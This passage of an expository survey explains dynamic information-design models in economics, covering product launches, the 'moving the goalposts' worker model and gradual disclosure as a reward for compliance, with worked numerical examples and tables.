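In the application to drugs, the irreversible act is the recall, and the public variable is the accumulating evidence on side effects. The company tolerates more risk than the regulator. If the regulator thinks the drug is fairly safe, the company runs one decisive trial late and withdraws the drug voluntarily if the result is bad. If the regulator is already worried, the company runs a series of weak trials, and any recall happens against its wishes. A company could gain by outsourcing its trials to a research organisation that is bound to carry them out, and the model predicts that such trials will be later and more informative than in-house ones. The paper supports this only with anecdotal evidence from individual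 recalls.

### A sender who wants action sooner

If the manager instead wants to launch before the executive does, the manager needs both a well-chosen test now and a way to commit to saying nothing afterwards.

Suppose a bad product has quality ½ instead of 0, and launching costs the executive 1 and the manager 0.4. The executive would launch a good product when the market reaches 2 and a bad one when it reaches 4. The market is now at 3 and her belief is 0.4, so she would launch immediately if she expected no more news. The manager would welcome this, since at this market size he wants even a bad product launched.

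But she does expect more news. If she holds off, he will want to run a test to speed her up, and she loses almost nothing by waiting a moment for it, so she waits. A partial test wouldn't get her to launch either, because she would wait for the rest. His best response is to reveal everything at once, after which she launches a good product immediately and delays a bad one until time 4. His expected payoff is 1.58. If he couldn't run tests, she would launch immediately and he would get 1.7.

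Orlov and colleagues prove that when the bias runs this way, immediate full disclosure is always an equilibrium, and essentially the only one if the market starts below the point at which she would launch a good product. The loss compared with silence arises under narrower conditions, but for a market size like the one above, it occurs in every equilibrium if her belief is only slightly above the level at which she would launch.

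A manager who could commit would avoid the problem. In a special case where bad products are worthless and the manager gets a private benefit from launching, the best plan at intermediate market sizes is to send the prosecutor's one-shot signal and then stay silent forever.

### Moving the goalposts

The executive in the launch game starts out waiting and loses nothing by continuing to wait. In other problems, the receiver loses something by continuing and may refuse to start. *Moving the goalposts* (Ely and Szydlowski, 2020) studies a worker (the receiver) who is uncertain about the difficulty of a task (how long it takes). The sender knows the difficulty, wants the worker to keep going, and decides what to tell him and when.

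A small example without discounting shows how the solution works. An easy task takes 4 months and a hard one takes 12. The reward for finishing is worth 10 months of effort to the worker. He can't tell for himself whether the task is done, and he gets the reward only if he has worked long enough by the time he quits. An easy task would leave him better off by the equivalent of 6 months of effort. A hard one would leave him worse off by 2, so he would never start a task he knew was hard. But after 2 months of work, a hard task has only 10 months left, and from then on it is worth finishing.

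Suppose the task is easy with probability 0.2. The worker won't start on his own, nor will he start on a promise to hear the truth later, because $0.2 \times 6 - 0.8 \times 2$ is negative. The sender has to make him more optimistic first, and does it in two stages:

- At the start, the sender tells the worker that the task is hard in a quarter of the cases where it is. He walks away. In all other cases the worker hears nothing, and his belief that the task is easy rises to 0.25.
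- The sender reveals the truth at some point between month two and month four. By then a worker with a hard task has at most ten months to go, and he carries on to the end.

At a belief of 0.25 the worker expects to break even, since $0.25 \times 6 = 0.75 \times 2$, so he is just willing to start. The sender gets far more work out of him this way than with any simpler plan:

| Plan | Expected months of work |
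|---|---|
| Say nothing, ever | 0 |
| Promise the truth at month four, with no first message | 0 |
| Reveal the truth at the start | 0.8 |
| One-shot signal at the start, then silence | 2 |
| First message, then the truth by month four | 8 |

The one-shot signal does badly for two reasons. Because the worker expects no later news, he needs a belief of 0.4 before he will start, so the sender can get him to start only half the time. He also stops after four months however hard the task is, because he never learns that a hard task is within reach.

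The figure of 0.25 follows from the condition that the worker can't lose on average, so his gains from easy tasks must cover his losses on hard ones. He gains 6 from each easy task. He loses 2 on each hard task he finishes, which gives the sender 12 months of work. The sender therefore does best to use the whole gain on hard tasks, three for every easy one. Making the worker continue on an easy task after it was finished would also use up the gain, but the sender would get only one month of work for each month of the worker's effort.

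If more than one in four tasks are easy, the sender has surplus left over after covering every hard task, and she uses it to delay telling the worker that an easy task is complete. With even odds, the worker would start unprompted, work for four months and quit, for an expected gain of 1, so the sender needs no first message. She tells him that an easy task is complete only at month six, two months late. If he hears nothing at that point, he knows he has a hard task with six months to go. His expected gain is still 1, but the sender gets nine months of work on average instead of four. Ely and Szydlowski call this kind of policy "leading on".

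The first message works only if the sender has something to reveal at the outset. *Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade* (Senkov, 2022) studies a startup whose project has two stages and must be finished by a fixed date. When the funding begins, neither the startup nor its investor knows how fast the work will go. If the project looks promising, the startup promises only to report when it is complete, and it may delay that report as above. If the project looks poor, this promise isn't enough to get the investor to start, so the startup also promises to admit by a certain date if it has not yet built a prototype. It chooses the latest date the investor will accept. The startup prefers to promise good news because a report of completion brings the investor a profit in return for a long period of funding, while a report of failure only saves him money by ending the funding.

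Staying silent and then revealing everything can be optimal even when the sender can pay the receiver. In *Feedback Design in Dynamic Moral Hazard*, an employer designs a worker's pay and feedback together and can check only whether performance has passed a threshold. Under the best scheme, the worker first works non-stop without feedback. He then gets full feedback and stops as soon as he passes the threshold. Silence gets more effort out of him, but a worker without feedback is more expensive to motivate.

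### Two actions, many dates

Zhao and colleagues' two-action theorem doesn't cover the executive or the worker, because their payoffs from stopping depend on the date. For the executive, "launch at 2", "launch at 4" and "never launch" are in effect three different actions. A receiver who learns the state can choose among them, and the sender can make the receiver wait for that choice. The worker likewise has three sensible plans: quit now, after four months, or after twelve.

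The manager doesn't need threats to make the executive wait, because the launch is final. If the executive could withdraw a failed product at no cost, she could launch today and still use next year's test result, so the manager would have to threaten to cancel the test if she didn't wait. With a final launch, the result is worthless to her once she has launched, even if the manager still publishes it.

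Koh and colleagues give a general version of the condition for waiting. Let $\tau$ be the date at which the receiver stops under the sender's plan, $p_\tau$ the belief at that date, and $U(p,t)$ the most the receiver can get by stopping at $t$ or later with no more news. The receiver keeps waiting if at every date $t$

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,U(p_\tau,\tau)\mid \tau>t\,\right] \;\ge\; U\!\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\,p_\tau\mid\tau>t\,\right],\,t\right).$$

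The left side is the receiver's expected payoff from following the plan, and the right side is his payoff from ignoring all future messages. For the worker who faces even odds, both sides equal 1 until month four. After that the right side falls, because extra months without news only add to his effort.

The condition also explains why silence works so well. If the sender splits "carry on" into several more detailed messages, some will be less encouraging than the average, and the receiver may stop after hearing one of those. A sender with commitment therefore loses nothing by merging them into a single message, which can be silence.

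According to Koh and colleagues, how long the silence should last before the receiver stops depends on the sender's attitude to risk about timing. A sender who dislikes uncertainty over the stopping date wants an initial period when the receiver never stops. If the sender likes that uncertainty, the best plan has no such period and leaves the receiver only just willing to continue at every date when stopping is possible.

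## Gradual disclosure as a reward

In the launch game and the worker's task, payoffs depend on the date, which largely determines when the sender should disclose information. Zhao and colleagues study a receiver who faces the same actions with the same payoffs in every period, so only the receiver's knowledge and what the sender owes the receiver change over time. The best plan then usually releases the information in pieces, each a reward for complying in the previous period. The two players are equally patient, so gradual disclosure has a different cause here than in *Getting the Agent to Wait* (2024), where it arises because the receiver is less patient than the sender.

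The consultant and the firm from the three-action example show how this works. In every period the firm can back the first product ($a_0$), back the second ($a_1$) or run the pilot project ($a^*$), and it can switch at any time. Each cell gives the consultant's payoff and then the firm's:

| | First product | Second product | Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First state | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, ½ |
| Second state | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 1, ½ |

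The firm initially assigns probability 1/3 to the second state, and the discount factor is 1/2. With no information, either product gives the firm an expected payoff of 2/3. Knowing the state would raise this to 4/3.

### Three simple plans

A one-shot signal earns the consultant nothing, because the pilot is never the firm's best action.

The consultant can instead promise the whole truth after a fixed number of periods of the pilot, as the product manager does. If the number is two, the pilot takes up 3/4 of the firm's discounted time, and the firm expects

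$$\tfrac34\times\tfrac12+\tfrac14\times\tfrac43=\tfrac{17}{24},$$

which is more than 2/3, so it accepts. If the number is three, the firm expects only 29/48, or about 0.60, and refuses. The consultant therefore gets two periods of the pilot, worth 3/4. The firm would have put up with about 2.3 periods, but the consultant can't ask for part of a period, and so the firm keeps a rent of 1/24.

Random full disclosure gets around this. After each period of the pilot, the consultant reveals everything with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise says nothing. A firm with a belief of 1/3 needs a continuation payoff of 5/6 to run the pilot now, so the smallest sufficient $\alpha$ solves

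$$\alpha\times\tfrac43+(1-\alpha)\times\tfrac23=\tfrac56,$$

which gives $\alpha=1/4$. The consultant's payoff $V$ then satisfies $V=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\times\tfrac34V$, so it is 4/5. In a 2021 draft, Zhao and colleagues point out that the fixed delay and the random one would earn the same in continuous time, where a delay can have any length.

Under both plans, the firm is equally likely to get an early answer in either state. The best plan earns 1285/1536, about 0.837, by treating the two states differently.

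### Keeping track of what the sender owes

A plan can depend on everything that has happened so far, so there are too many plans to compare one by one. The receiver's belief alone is not enough to summarize the past, because the consultant owes something to a firm that has just run the pilot in return for a promise, but owes nothing to a firm with the same belief in the first period. Zhao and colleagues therefore summarize the past with two variables, the belief $p$ and the promised payoff $w$, which is the total discounted payoff that the sender must deliver to the receiver from now on.

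Let $V(p,w)$ be the most the sender can earn from a receiver with belief $p$ to whom it owes $w$. In each period the sender chooses a set of possible messages. Message $s$ has probability $\lambda_s$ and moves the belief to $p_s$. It comes with a recommended action $a_s$ and a promise $w_s$ for the next period onward. If $v(a,p)$ is the sender's payoff in one period, then

$$V(p,w)=\max\sum_s\lambda_s\big[(1-\delta)\,v(a_s,p_s)+\delta V(p_s,w_s)\big],$$

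subject to three constraints:

- **Compliance.** After every message, following the recommendation must be worth at least as much as ignoring the sender for good: $(1-\delta)u(a_s,p_s)+\delta w_s\ge m(p_s)$.
- **Promise-keeping.** On average, the messages must deliver what the sender owes: $\sum_s\lambda_s[(1-\delta)u(a_s,p_s)+\delta w_s]\ge w$.
- **Averaging.** The new beliefs must average to the old one: $\sum_s\lambda_s p_s=p$.

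Each promise $w_s$ must also lie between $m(p_s)$, what the receiver can secure alone, and $M(p_s)$, what it gets from full disclosure. At the start, the sender need promise the receiver no more than $m(p_0)$, so the value of the whole problem is $V(p_0,m(p_0))$.

Exactly one function $V$ solves the equation, even though $V$ appears on both sides. If two guesses for $V$ differ by at most some amount, substituting each into the right side gives two functions that differ by at most $\delta$ times that amount. Repeating the substitution therefore shrinks any error towards zero.

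The rest of the analysis relies on two properties of that function. It never rises with $w$, because a plan that meets a large promise also meets a smaller one. It is also concave in the pair $(p,w)$. At a pair halfway between two others, the sender can first send a signal that moves the belief to that of one pair or the other, then follow the plan for that pair, so it earns at least the average of the two values.

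### Why compliance stops for good

Under an optimal plan, a receiver who stops taking $a^*$ never takes it again. Suppose instead that a plan has the receiver take some other action today and return to $a^*$ later. The sender earns nothing today, and the receiver gets no more than it could with no information. If the sender skipped today's period and started the later part of the plan at once, the receiver would be at least as well off. The sender would get the same stream of payoffs one period earlier, which is better unless that stream is worth zero. In a quitting game, the rules make stopping final. Here the receiver could return to $a^*$ at any time, but the sender has no reason to reward it with information for doing so.

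Whenever the sender lets the receiver stop, it may as well reveal the state completely. The sender expects nothing more from the receiver at that point, so it loses nothing by doing so, and the increase in the receiver's payoff counts towards what the sender owes.

The sender also needs only one message to ask for $a^*$. If a plan has two such messages, the sender does at least as well by merging them into one with the average belief and the average promise, because $V$ is concave. Three messages are therefore enough: "carry on", "it is the first state" and "it is the second state".

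How much should "carry on" promise? The receiver complies if its continuation payoff is at least

$$w(p)=\frac{m(p)-(1-\delta)\,u(a^*,p)}{\delta},$$

and some optimal plan promises exactly this much every time, which leaves the receiver indifferent between complying and walking away. If the sender hands over more information than one period of compliance requires, it has less left to pay for the next. The two-period delay breaks this rule. By its second period the firm expects 11/12 from running the pilot and 2/3 from refusing, so the consultant is paying much more than the firm would have accepted.

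All of this holds for any number of states, but the full description of the best plan, which comes next, requires exactly two.

### The plan, region by region

The promise $w(p)$ is feasible only if it is no larger than $M(p)$. Zhao and colleagues write $Q^1$ for the set of beliefs that pass this test:

$$Q^1=\{\,p:(1-\delta)\,u(a^*,p)+\delta M(p)\ge m(p)\,\}.$$

If the set is not empty, it is an interval with endpoints $\underline q$ and $\bar q$, the promise thresholds (1/6 and 1/2 for the firm). If it is empty, no plan ever achieves compliance.

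The plan also depends on which state has the higher ratio of the receiver's loss to the sender's gain when an informed receiver chooses $a^*$. The states are labeled so that this ratio is at least as high in the second state, where $p=1$, as in the first. For the firm, the ratio is ½ in the first state and 3/2 in the second.

When the prior is below $\underline q$, even full disclosure next period isn't enough to make the receiver take $a^*$, so the sender has to change the belief first. It reveals the first state with a probability chosen so that, if it reveals nothing, the belief rises exactly to $\underline q$. The receiver then takes $a^*$ once and learns the state in the next period. At a prior of 1/10, the consultant reveals the first state with probability 2/5 and otherwise gets one period of the pilot, for an expected payoff of 0.3.

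**A prior that is too high.** When the prior is above a cutoff $q^*$, the sender reveals the second state with some probability, and otherwise the belief falls to $q^*$. This cutoff can't be higher than $\bar q$, but it can be lower. In that case, the sender does better at some priors to disclose something first, even though a promise alone would secure compliance. For the firm, $q^*$ is 1/3. At a prior of ½, the firm would run the pilot once in return for the truth, and that exchange is worth ½ to the consultant. If the consultant instead starts by revealing the second state with probability ¼, the belief otherwise falls to 1/3, from which the best plan earns 0.837. This happens with probability ¾, so the consultant's expected payoff is about 0.63.

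This differs from Ely and Szydlowski's worker, who gets a first message only if the promise of later news is not enough to make him start. Disclosing first may give the receiver a rent, which the sender accepts because the lower belief reduces the reward needed for later compliance. In the consultant's case, the first message gives the firm no rent. The second product is a best choice both at a belief of 1/3 and at certainty, so the message doesn't improve the firm's expected payoff from acting alone.

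**A prior in between.** From $\underline q$ to $q^*$ the sender says nothing in the first period and asks for $a^*$ in return for $w(p)$. In the next period it has to pay. It reveals the second state with probability $1-\lambda$, and otherwise the belief falls to some $\varphi$, where it asks for $a^*$ again. Two equations fix both numbers:

$$\lambda\varphi+(1-\lambda)=p,\qquad \lambda\,m(\varphi)+(1-\lambda)\,m(1)=w(p).$$

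The solution is easy to find on a graph of $m$. A straight line from the right-hand end of the graph, $(1,m(1))$, through the point $(p,w(p))$ meets the graph again at $\varphi$. The sender then repeats the step from $\varphi$, and the belief falls each time the receiver complies.

The reward takes this form for two reasons. First, the sender must sometimes give up $a^*$ to reward the receiver at all. Since it doesn't care which other action the receiver takes, it can choose when to give up $a^*$, and it prefers to do so in the state where the receiver loses more by taking $a^*$. Second, the sender wants to keep the receiver taking $a^*$ with the highest possible probability, so it moves the belief after the "carry on" message as little as it can and makes the other message as informative as possible.

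Eventually the line may meet the graph below $\underline q$, at a belief where the receiver would no longer comply whatever the sender promised. The sender then uses all three messages. It reveals the first state or the second with high probability, and otherwise leaves the belief at exactly $\underline q$. In that case, the receiver takes $a^*$ one last time, and the sender reveals everything in the following period.

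From the second period on, the sender delivers exactly what it promised, and any rent comes from the first message. This is why Zhao and colleagues can write promise-keeping as an inequality, whereas Ely's earlier formulation uses an equality.

To prove that the plan is optimal, they calculate its payoff for every pair $(p,w)$ and check the result against a test. A feasible plan is optimal if its payoff function is concave, never rises with $w$, and satisfies

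$$V(p,m(p))\ge(1-\delta)\,v(a^*,p)+\delta V(p,w(p))$$

throughout $Q^1$. The inequality says that asking for one more period of $a^*$ at the lowest possible price can't improve on the plan. The choice of $q^*$ makes the function concave. If the consultant waited at every belief up to ½, its payoff there would be ½, while a mixture of the outcomes at 1/3 and at certainty gives 0.63, so the function would sag below a straight line. Starting with a signal replaces the sagging part with the line, just as the concave envelope does in one-shot persuasion.

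### The consultant's best plan

At a belief of 1/3 the firm needs a promise of 5/6. The consultant says nothing in the first period, and the firm runs the pilot. In the second period the consultant reveals the second state with probability 1/12. Otherwise the belief falls to 3/11, where the firm's best payoff on its own is 8/11. The promise holds exactly:

$$\tfrac{11}{12}\times\tfrac{8}{11}+\tfrac1{12}\times2=\tfrac56.$$

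Random full disclosure gives the firm the same expected payoff of 5/6, but it ends the pilot with probability ¼, compared with 1/12 under the consultant's plan. Learning that the state is the second raises the firm's payoff from 2/3 to 2. This gain of 4/3 is twice the average gain from full disclosure, and it accounts for two thirds of the firm's expected gain under the plan. The rest comes from the message to carry on, which makes the firm more confident in the first product, and that confidence is worth something to the firm even while it runs the pilot.

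In the third period the pilot continues with probability 39/44, and the belief falls to 7/39. The firm now needs a promise of 89/78, or about 1.14, and full disclosure would give it only about 1.18, so the consultant has to reveal nearly everything. In the fourth period the consultant reveals the first state with probability 113/156 and the second with probability 25/156. With the remaining probability of 3/26, the belief falls to 1/6, the firm runs the pilot for a fourth time, and it learns the state in the fifth period.

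| Period | Belief if the pilot continues | Chance that it gets this far | Opportunity cost of the pilot | Value of information left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 3/11 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 7/39 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 1/6 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

With a discount factor of ½, the firm's expected gain from the next message has to equal this period's opportunity cost. The consultant therefore gives the firm a quarter of the information's remaining value after the first period, about 42% after the second, 89% after the third and all of it after the fourth. Each disclosure leaves less to disclose and makes the firm surer of the first product, so the next disclosure has to be larger.

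The consultant's payoff is the sum of the chances in the table, each with its discounted weight:

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac14\times\tfrac{11}{12}+\tfrac18\times\tfrac{13}{16}+\tfrac1{16}\times\tfrac{3}{32}=\tfrac{1285}{1536}\approx0.837.$$

The firm always learns the truth by the fifth period, but its expected payoff is exactly 2/3, the same as without the consultant. Its gain from the information offsets what it loses by spending periods on the pilot.

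### Why the states deserve different treatment

Both random full disclosure and the best plan leave the firm with 2/3, so the consultant's extra 0.037 can't come from a smaller rent. An accounting identity shows where it does come from. Let $s$ again be the discounted share of time in which the receiver takes $a^*$, and $x$ its average belief over that time. Suppose that it knows the state whenever it does anything else. Its payoff is then what it would get from knowing the state throughout, $M(p_0)$, less what it loses by taking $a^*$. If the sender leaves it a rent of $c$, this means

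$$M(p_0)-s\,[\,M(x)-u(a^*,x)\,]=m(p_0)+c.$$

Solving for $s$ gives the sender's payoff:

$$s\,v(a^*,x)=\frac{v(a^*,x)}{M(x)-u(a^*,x)}\,\big[\,M(p_0)-m(p_0)-c\,\big].$$

The bracket on the right is the sender's budget, the value of information at the start less any rent. The fraction is what the sender gets for each unit of the budget. Its denominator measures the cost of $a^*$ against knowing the truth, and so differs from the opportunity cost in the last table, which measures it against the best action at the current belief. For the firm, the cost in the denominator is ½ in the first state and 3/2 in the second, or $\tfrac12+x$ on average. The consultant's payoff is therefore

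$$\frac{\tfrac23-c}{\tfrac12+x}.$$

| Plan | Firm's rent | Average belief during the pilot | Consultant's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot persuasion | 0 | no pilot | 0 |
| Full disclosure after two periods | 1/24 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| Random full disclosure | 0 | 1/3 | 4/5 |
| Best plan | 0 | 0.297 | 0.837 |

(The published article gives the average belief as 0.197, but its own formula yields 0.297.)

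Random full disclosure removes the rent and leaves the average belief at the prior. The best plan also lowers the average belief, because it ends the pilot early more often in the second state. The pilot takes up 80% of discounted time in both states under random full disclosure, but about 88% in the first state and 75% in the second under the best plan. An informed firm loses three times as much from a period of the pilot in the second state, so for each period the consultant gives up there, on average, it can add three in the first. Because the first state is twice as likely, those three periods raise the pilot's share of time there by only 1.5 times as much as the share falls in the second state, or about 8 percentage points for 5½.

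In their 2021 draft, Zhao and colleagues consider a receiver who decides only once, at the start, whether to accept a plan. Applied to this example, their solution has the firm run the pilot forever in the first state and for two thirds of the time in the second, which earns the consultant 8/9, or about 0.889. A firm that can reconsider would switch to the first product once the pilot had run so long that only the first state could explain it. The firm's ability to reconsider therefore reduces the consultant's payoff from 0.889 to 0.837.

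If the ratio of the receiver's cost to the sender's benefit is the same in both states, there is nothing to gain from treating them differently. The fraction in the payoff formula is then the same at every $x$, so no plan can earn more than that constant times the full value of information. Random full disclosure reaches this limit from any prior in $Q^1$, provided that $a^*$ is not the receiver's best action in either state. The probability of disclosure after each period of compliance is

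$$\alpha=\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\cdot\frac{m(p_0)-u(a^*,p_0)}{M(p_0)-m(p_0)},$$

which is the opportunity cost relative to the value of information, adjusted for discounting.

For example, suppose the pilot earned the consultant 3 in the second state instead of 1, and everything else stayed the same. The ratio would be ½ in both states, and random full disclosure and the gradual plan would both earn 4/3. The gradual plan yields more of the pilot overall but less of it in the state where the consultant's fee is higher. If the fee in the second state were above 3, the consultant would do best to reveal the first state as the reward, and the belief would rise during the pilot.

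### When the receiver never learns the state

The firm always learns the truth because the pilot is never its best action. The pilot's opportunity cost is at least 1/6 at any belief, so the consultant can't keep the pilot going with ever smaller disclosures and eventually has nothing left to reveal. Zhao and colleagues prove that whenever $a^*$ is never a best action, the receiver learns the state within a fixed number of periods.

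If $a^*$ is the receiver's best action at some beliefs, the sender may be able to stop rewarding her with information. Suppose the judge who rules on custody every month has a discount factor of ½ and an initial belief in guilt of 0.4, which is below her one-period threshold of ½. Under the gradual plan, she orders custody in the first month. In the second, the prosecutor proves the suspect innocent with probability 0.4, and otherwise her belief in guilt rises to 2/3. At that belief she is willing to order custody without the promise of more information, so the prosecutor discloses nothing more and the suspect stays in custody permanently. The prosecutor's payoff is 0.8, the same as under the one-shot signal, as the two-action theorem implies, although the one-shot signal would raise her belief only to ½ when it didn't prove innocence.

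With three actions, the prior matters more. Suppose the pilot pays the firm 0.7 in both states instead of ½. The pilot is then the firm's best action at beliefs from 0.3 to 0.35. Consider one prior just above this range and another below it.

- At a prior of 0.36 the firm gives up only 0.02 a period by running the pilot. In the second period the consultant reveals the second state with probability of about 3%, and otherwise the belief drops to 0.34. The pilot then continues forever with no further disclosure.
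- At a prior of 0.25 the consultant could use a one-shot signal that raises the belief to 0.3 with probability 5/6, after which the pilot would run forever. This earns 0.83. The gradual plan earns 0.94, although it moves the belief down and away from the range where the firm would run the pilot willingly. The firm complies for at most six periods and then knows the state.

So the sender may pass up a belief at which the receiver would comply forever without further disclosure. In the second case, raising the belief to 0.3 would mean revealing the first state, and the consultant would then lose the firm for good in the state where the pilot costs an informed firm less (0.3 a period, against 1.3 in the second state).

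In general, let $\underline p$ be the lowest belief at which $a^*$ is a best action, and assume that $a^*$ is not best when the receiver is certain of the second state. There is a belief $q^\infty$, about 0.39 in the example with the better pilot, from which one reward lowers the receiver's belief exactly to $\underline p$. From any prior between $\underline p$ and $q^\infty$, rewards never push the belief below $\underline p$, and the receiver may keep taking $a^*$ forever. If $q^*$ is no higher than $q^\infty$, the same is true of every higher prior short of certainty, because the sender's first message may lower the belief to $q^*$. From all other priors, the receiver learns the state in finite time.

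The belief may take several steps to enter the range where $a^*$ is best, or may never enter it. If another action is best just above the range, the receiver's loss from taking $a^*$ instead shrinks towards zero as the belief falls towards the range's upper edge, the one-period threshold. The sender then needs to disclose less information each period as a reward, so the belief moves in smaller steps. It can approach the threshold forever without reaching it, as the sender reveals the second state with ever smaller probability.

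## How the players' discount rates change the policy

The consultant's plan in the three-action example is optimal when both players have a discount factor of ½. If both are more patient, the firm complies over a wider range of beliefs and learns the state later, but the consultant earns only slightly more. The policy changes far more when one player is more patient than the other, because they then value a delay differently.

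### When both players are more patient

The firm runs the pilot in return for the truth next period if its belief $p$ lies in $Q^1$. With the firm's payoffs, this means

$$\tfrac12(1-\delta)+\delta(1+p)\;\ge\;\max(1-p,\,2p).$$

Comparing the left side with $1-p$ gives the lower end of the interval, and comparing it with $2p$ gives the upper end:

$$\frac{1-\delta}{2(1+\delta)}\;\le\; p\;\le\;\frac{1+\delta}{2(2-\delta)}.$$

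The two ends of the interval meet at a belief of 1/3 when $\delta=1/5$. When $\delta$ is below 1/5, the interval is empty because the firm cares too little about next period to run the pilot, even in return for the whole truth. The formula gives the familiar ranges of 1/6 to 1/2 at $\delta=1/2$ and about 0.03 to 0.86 at $\delta=0.9$.

Now take random full disclosure from the prior of 1/3. The consultant has to reveal the state with probability $\alpha=(1-\delta)/4\delta$ after each period of the pilot, and the payoff $V$ satisfies $V=(1-\delta)+\delta(1-\alpha)V$. Since $\delta\alpha=(1-\delta)/4$,

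$$V=\frac{1-\delta}{(1-\delta)+\delta\alpha}=\frac45$$

at every discount factor from 1/5 upward. A more patient firm needs a smaller chance of disclosure each period, so the pilot runs for more periods, but each of them makes up a smaller part of the consultant's total payoff. The two effects cancel exactly.

The best plan gains a little from patience. Zhao and colleagues work it out only for $\delta=½$, and the other rows below come from applying the same steps to other discount factors.

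| Discount factor | Average periods of the pilot, random full disclosure | Consultant's payoff | Most periods of the pilot, best plan | Consultant's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.837 |
| 0.9 | 36 | 0.8 | 26 | 0.858 |
| 0.99 | 396 | 0.8 | 275 | 0.861 |

At $\delta=0.2$ the consultant can offer only full disclosure of the state in exchange for one period of the pilot, so it cannot treat the two states differently. At higher discount factors the lower promise threshold is close to zero, so the consultant can keep rewarding the firm by revealing only the second state, where an informed firm loses most by running the pilot, until the firm is almost sure of the first. As $\delta$ approaches 1, the consultant's payoff approaches 31/36, or about 0.861, which is still below the 8/9 it would get from a firm that couldn't reconsider.

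Zhao and colleagues prove that, excluding priors from which the receiver may never learn the state, the latest date at which the receiver learns it rises with $\delta$ and grows without bound as $\delta$ approaches 1. Measured in discounted time, however, the delay hardly changes. A pilot that runs to the last possible period takes up about 94% of discounted time in each of the last three rows.

Patience doesn't always postpone disclosure. *Dynamic Competitive Persuasion* (2018) describes a model by Au in which a single sender tries to persuade a receiver to take one irreversible action. In one version, the sender reveals everything almost immediately as both players become extremely patient. Liu points out that Au's receiver has private information and that the sender discloses in stages to screen receiver types, whereas the consultant discloses to reward repeated compliance.

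### Fixed dates and random dates

Continuous time is easier to work in when the players' patience differs. A player with discount rate $r$ gives a payoff at time $t$ the weight $e^{-rt}$, so a higher rate means less patience. The sender's rate is $r_S$ and the receiver's is $r_R$.

In *Getting the Agent to Wait*, a receiver collects information before making one decision and can stop at any time. The sender cares only about how long the receiver stays. Applications include a law firm that bills by the hour and a website that earns money from advertising.

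In a simple version, the sender can reveal either everything or nothing. The decision is worth 1 to the receiver if the receiver knows the truth and ½ if not, and the receiver discounts at 10% a month. If the sender promises to reveal the truth at a fixed date $T$, the receiver waits if $e^{-0.1T}\ge ½$, so the delay can be up to 6.9 months.

A sender who values every month equally can do better by revealing the truth at a random date than at a fixed one. Suppose the truth arrives after either 5.9 or 7.9 months, with equal probability. The average wait is the same as with a fixed date of 6.9 months, but the receiver's expected payoff rises from 0.5 to about 0.5025. Discounting makes the receiver's payoff a convex function of the date, so the receiver gains more from waiting one month less than it loses from waiting one month more. The sender can then push both dates back a little and still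 keep the receiver.

A wider spread would help even more if the receiver couldn't leave partway through. With equal chances of 1.9 and 11.9 months, the receiver would be glad to start waiting. But if it had heard nothing after 1.9 months, it would know that the truth was ten months away. Waiting would then be worth only 0.37, so it would leave. The sender's best plan keeps the receiver just willing to stay at every moment. It reveals the truth through a Poisson process at a constant rate of 10% a month, which means that news is equally likely in every short interval of a given length, however long the receiver has already waited. The average wait is ten months, 44% more than under the best fixed date.

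If the sender discounts too, the comparison depends on whose payoff curves more. Let $y=e^{-r_ST}$. As a share of what it would get from keeping the receiver forever, the sender's payoff from keeping it until $T$ is $1-y$. The weight the receiver puts on a decision at $T$ is

$$e^{-r_RT}=y^{\,r_R/r_S}.$$

If the receiver is less patient than the sender, the exponent is above 1 and the function is convex. Spreading out the dates while holding the average of $y$ constant leaves the sender's payoff unchanged and raises the receiver's, and the sender can use that gain to lengthen the delay. If the sender is less patient, the function is concave, so spreading out the dates lowers the receiver's payoff and the sender does better with a fixed date. The table shows the sender's payoff when the receiver discounts at 10% a month.

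| Sender's monthly discount rate | Truth after 6.9 months | Truth at a constant rate of 10% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.75 | 0.67 |

With equal rates the relationship is a straight line, so nobody gains or loses from randomness in the date. The consultant's fixed and random delays would therefore earn the same if a fixed delay did not have to be a whole number of periods. The curvature of discounting also does not explain the consultant's gradual disclosure.

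*Getting the Agent to Wait* also expresses the argument through the marginal cost of engagement, which is what an extra moment of waiting costs the receiver divided by what it is worth to the sender. At date $T$ this is

$$r_R\,e^{-(r_R-r_S)T}.$$

If the receiver is less patient than the sender, the loss from delay shrinks over time. The sender then discloses some information early so that it can hold back the rest until later, when delay causes a smaller loss. If the sender is less patient, the loss grows over time, and the sender would have to follow any early disclosure with even faster disclosure later.

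### Which state to reveal first

In the full model, the receiver also updates its belief while it waits. Suppose it forecasts which of two states is true, and its payoff is 1 minus twice the squared error of the forecast. At belief $p$, the decision is worth $v(p)=1-2p(1-p)$, which is ½ at even odds and 1 at certainty. Let the prior be 0.75 and the receiver's discount rate stay at 10% a month.

An impatient sender says nothing for 4.7 months and then reveals everything. The delay $t$ satisfies $e^{-0.1t}v(1) = v(0.75)$, so the receiver gains nothing overall.

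A patient sender has two phases:

- For the first 3.5 months, the only possible news is that the likelier state is true. This news arrives quickly at first, at a rate of about 50% a month, and slows down to 10%. If it doesn't arrive, the receiver's belief falls towards ½. By the end of this phase the sender has revealed the state with probability ½.
- From then on the sender reveals both states at the same rate of 10% a month. Silence no longer says anything about the state, so the belief stays at ½.

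The sender steers the belief to ½ because the receiver has the most to learn there and will wait longest for a given rate of news. The consultant similarly reveals one state first to move the belief to where compliance is easier to obtain. For a sender who doesn't discount, the two-phase plan yields an average stay of 7.3 months, compared with 4.7 under the fixed date.

The general result requires only that $v$ be smooth, strictly convex and symmetric around ½. The sender's discount rate affects the policy only through being above or below the receiver's, so a sender who is slightly more impatient than the receiver chooses the same date as one who is much more impatient.

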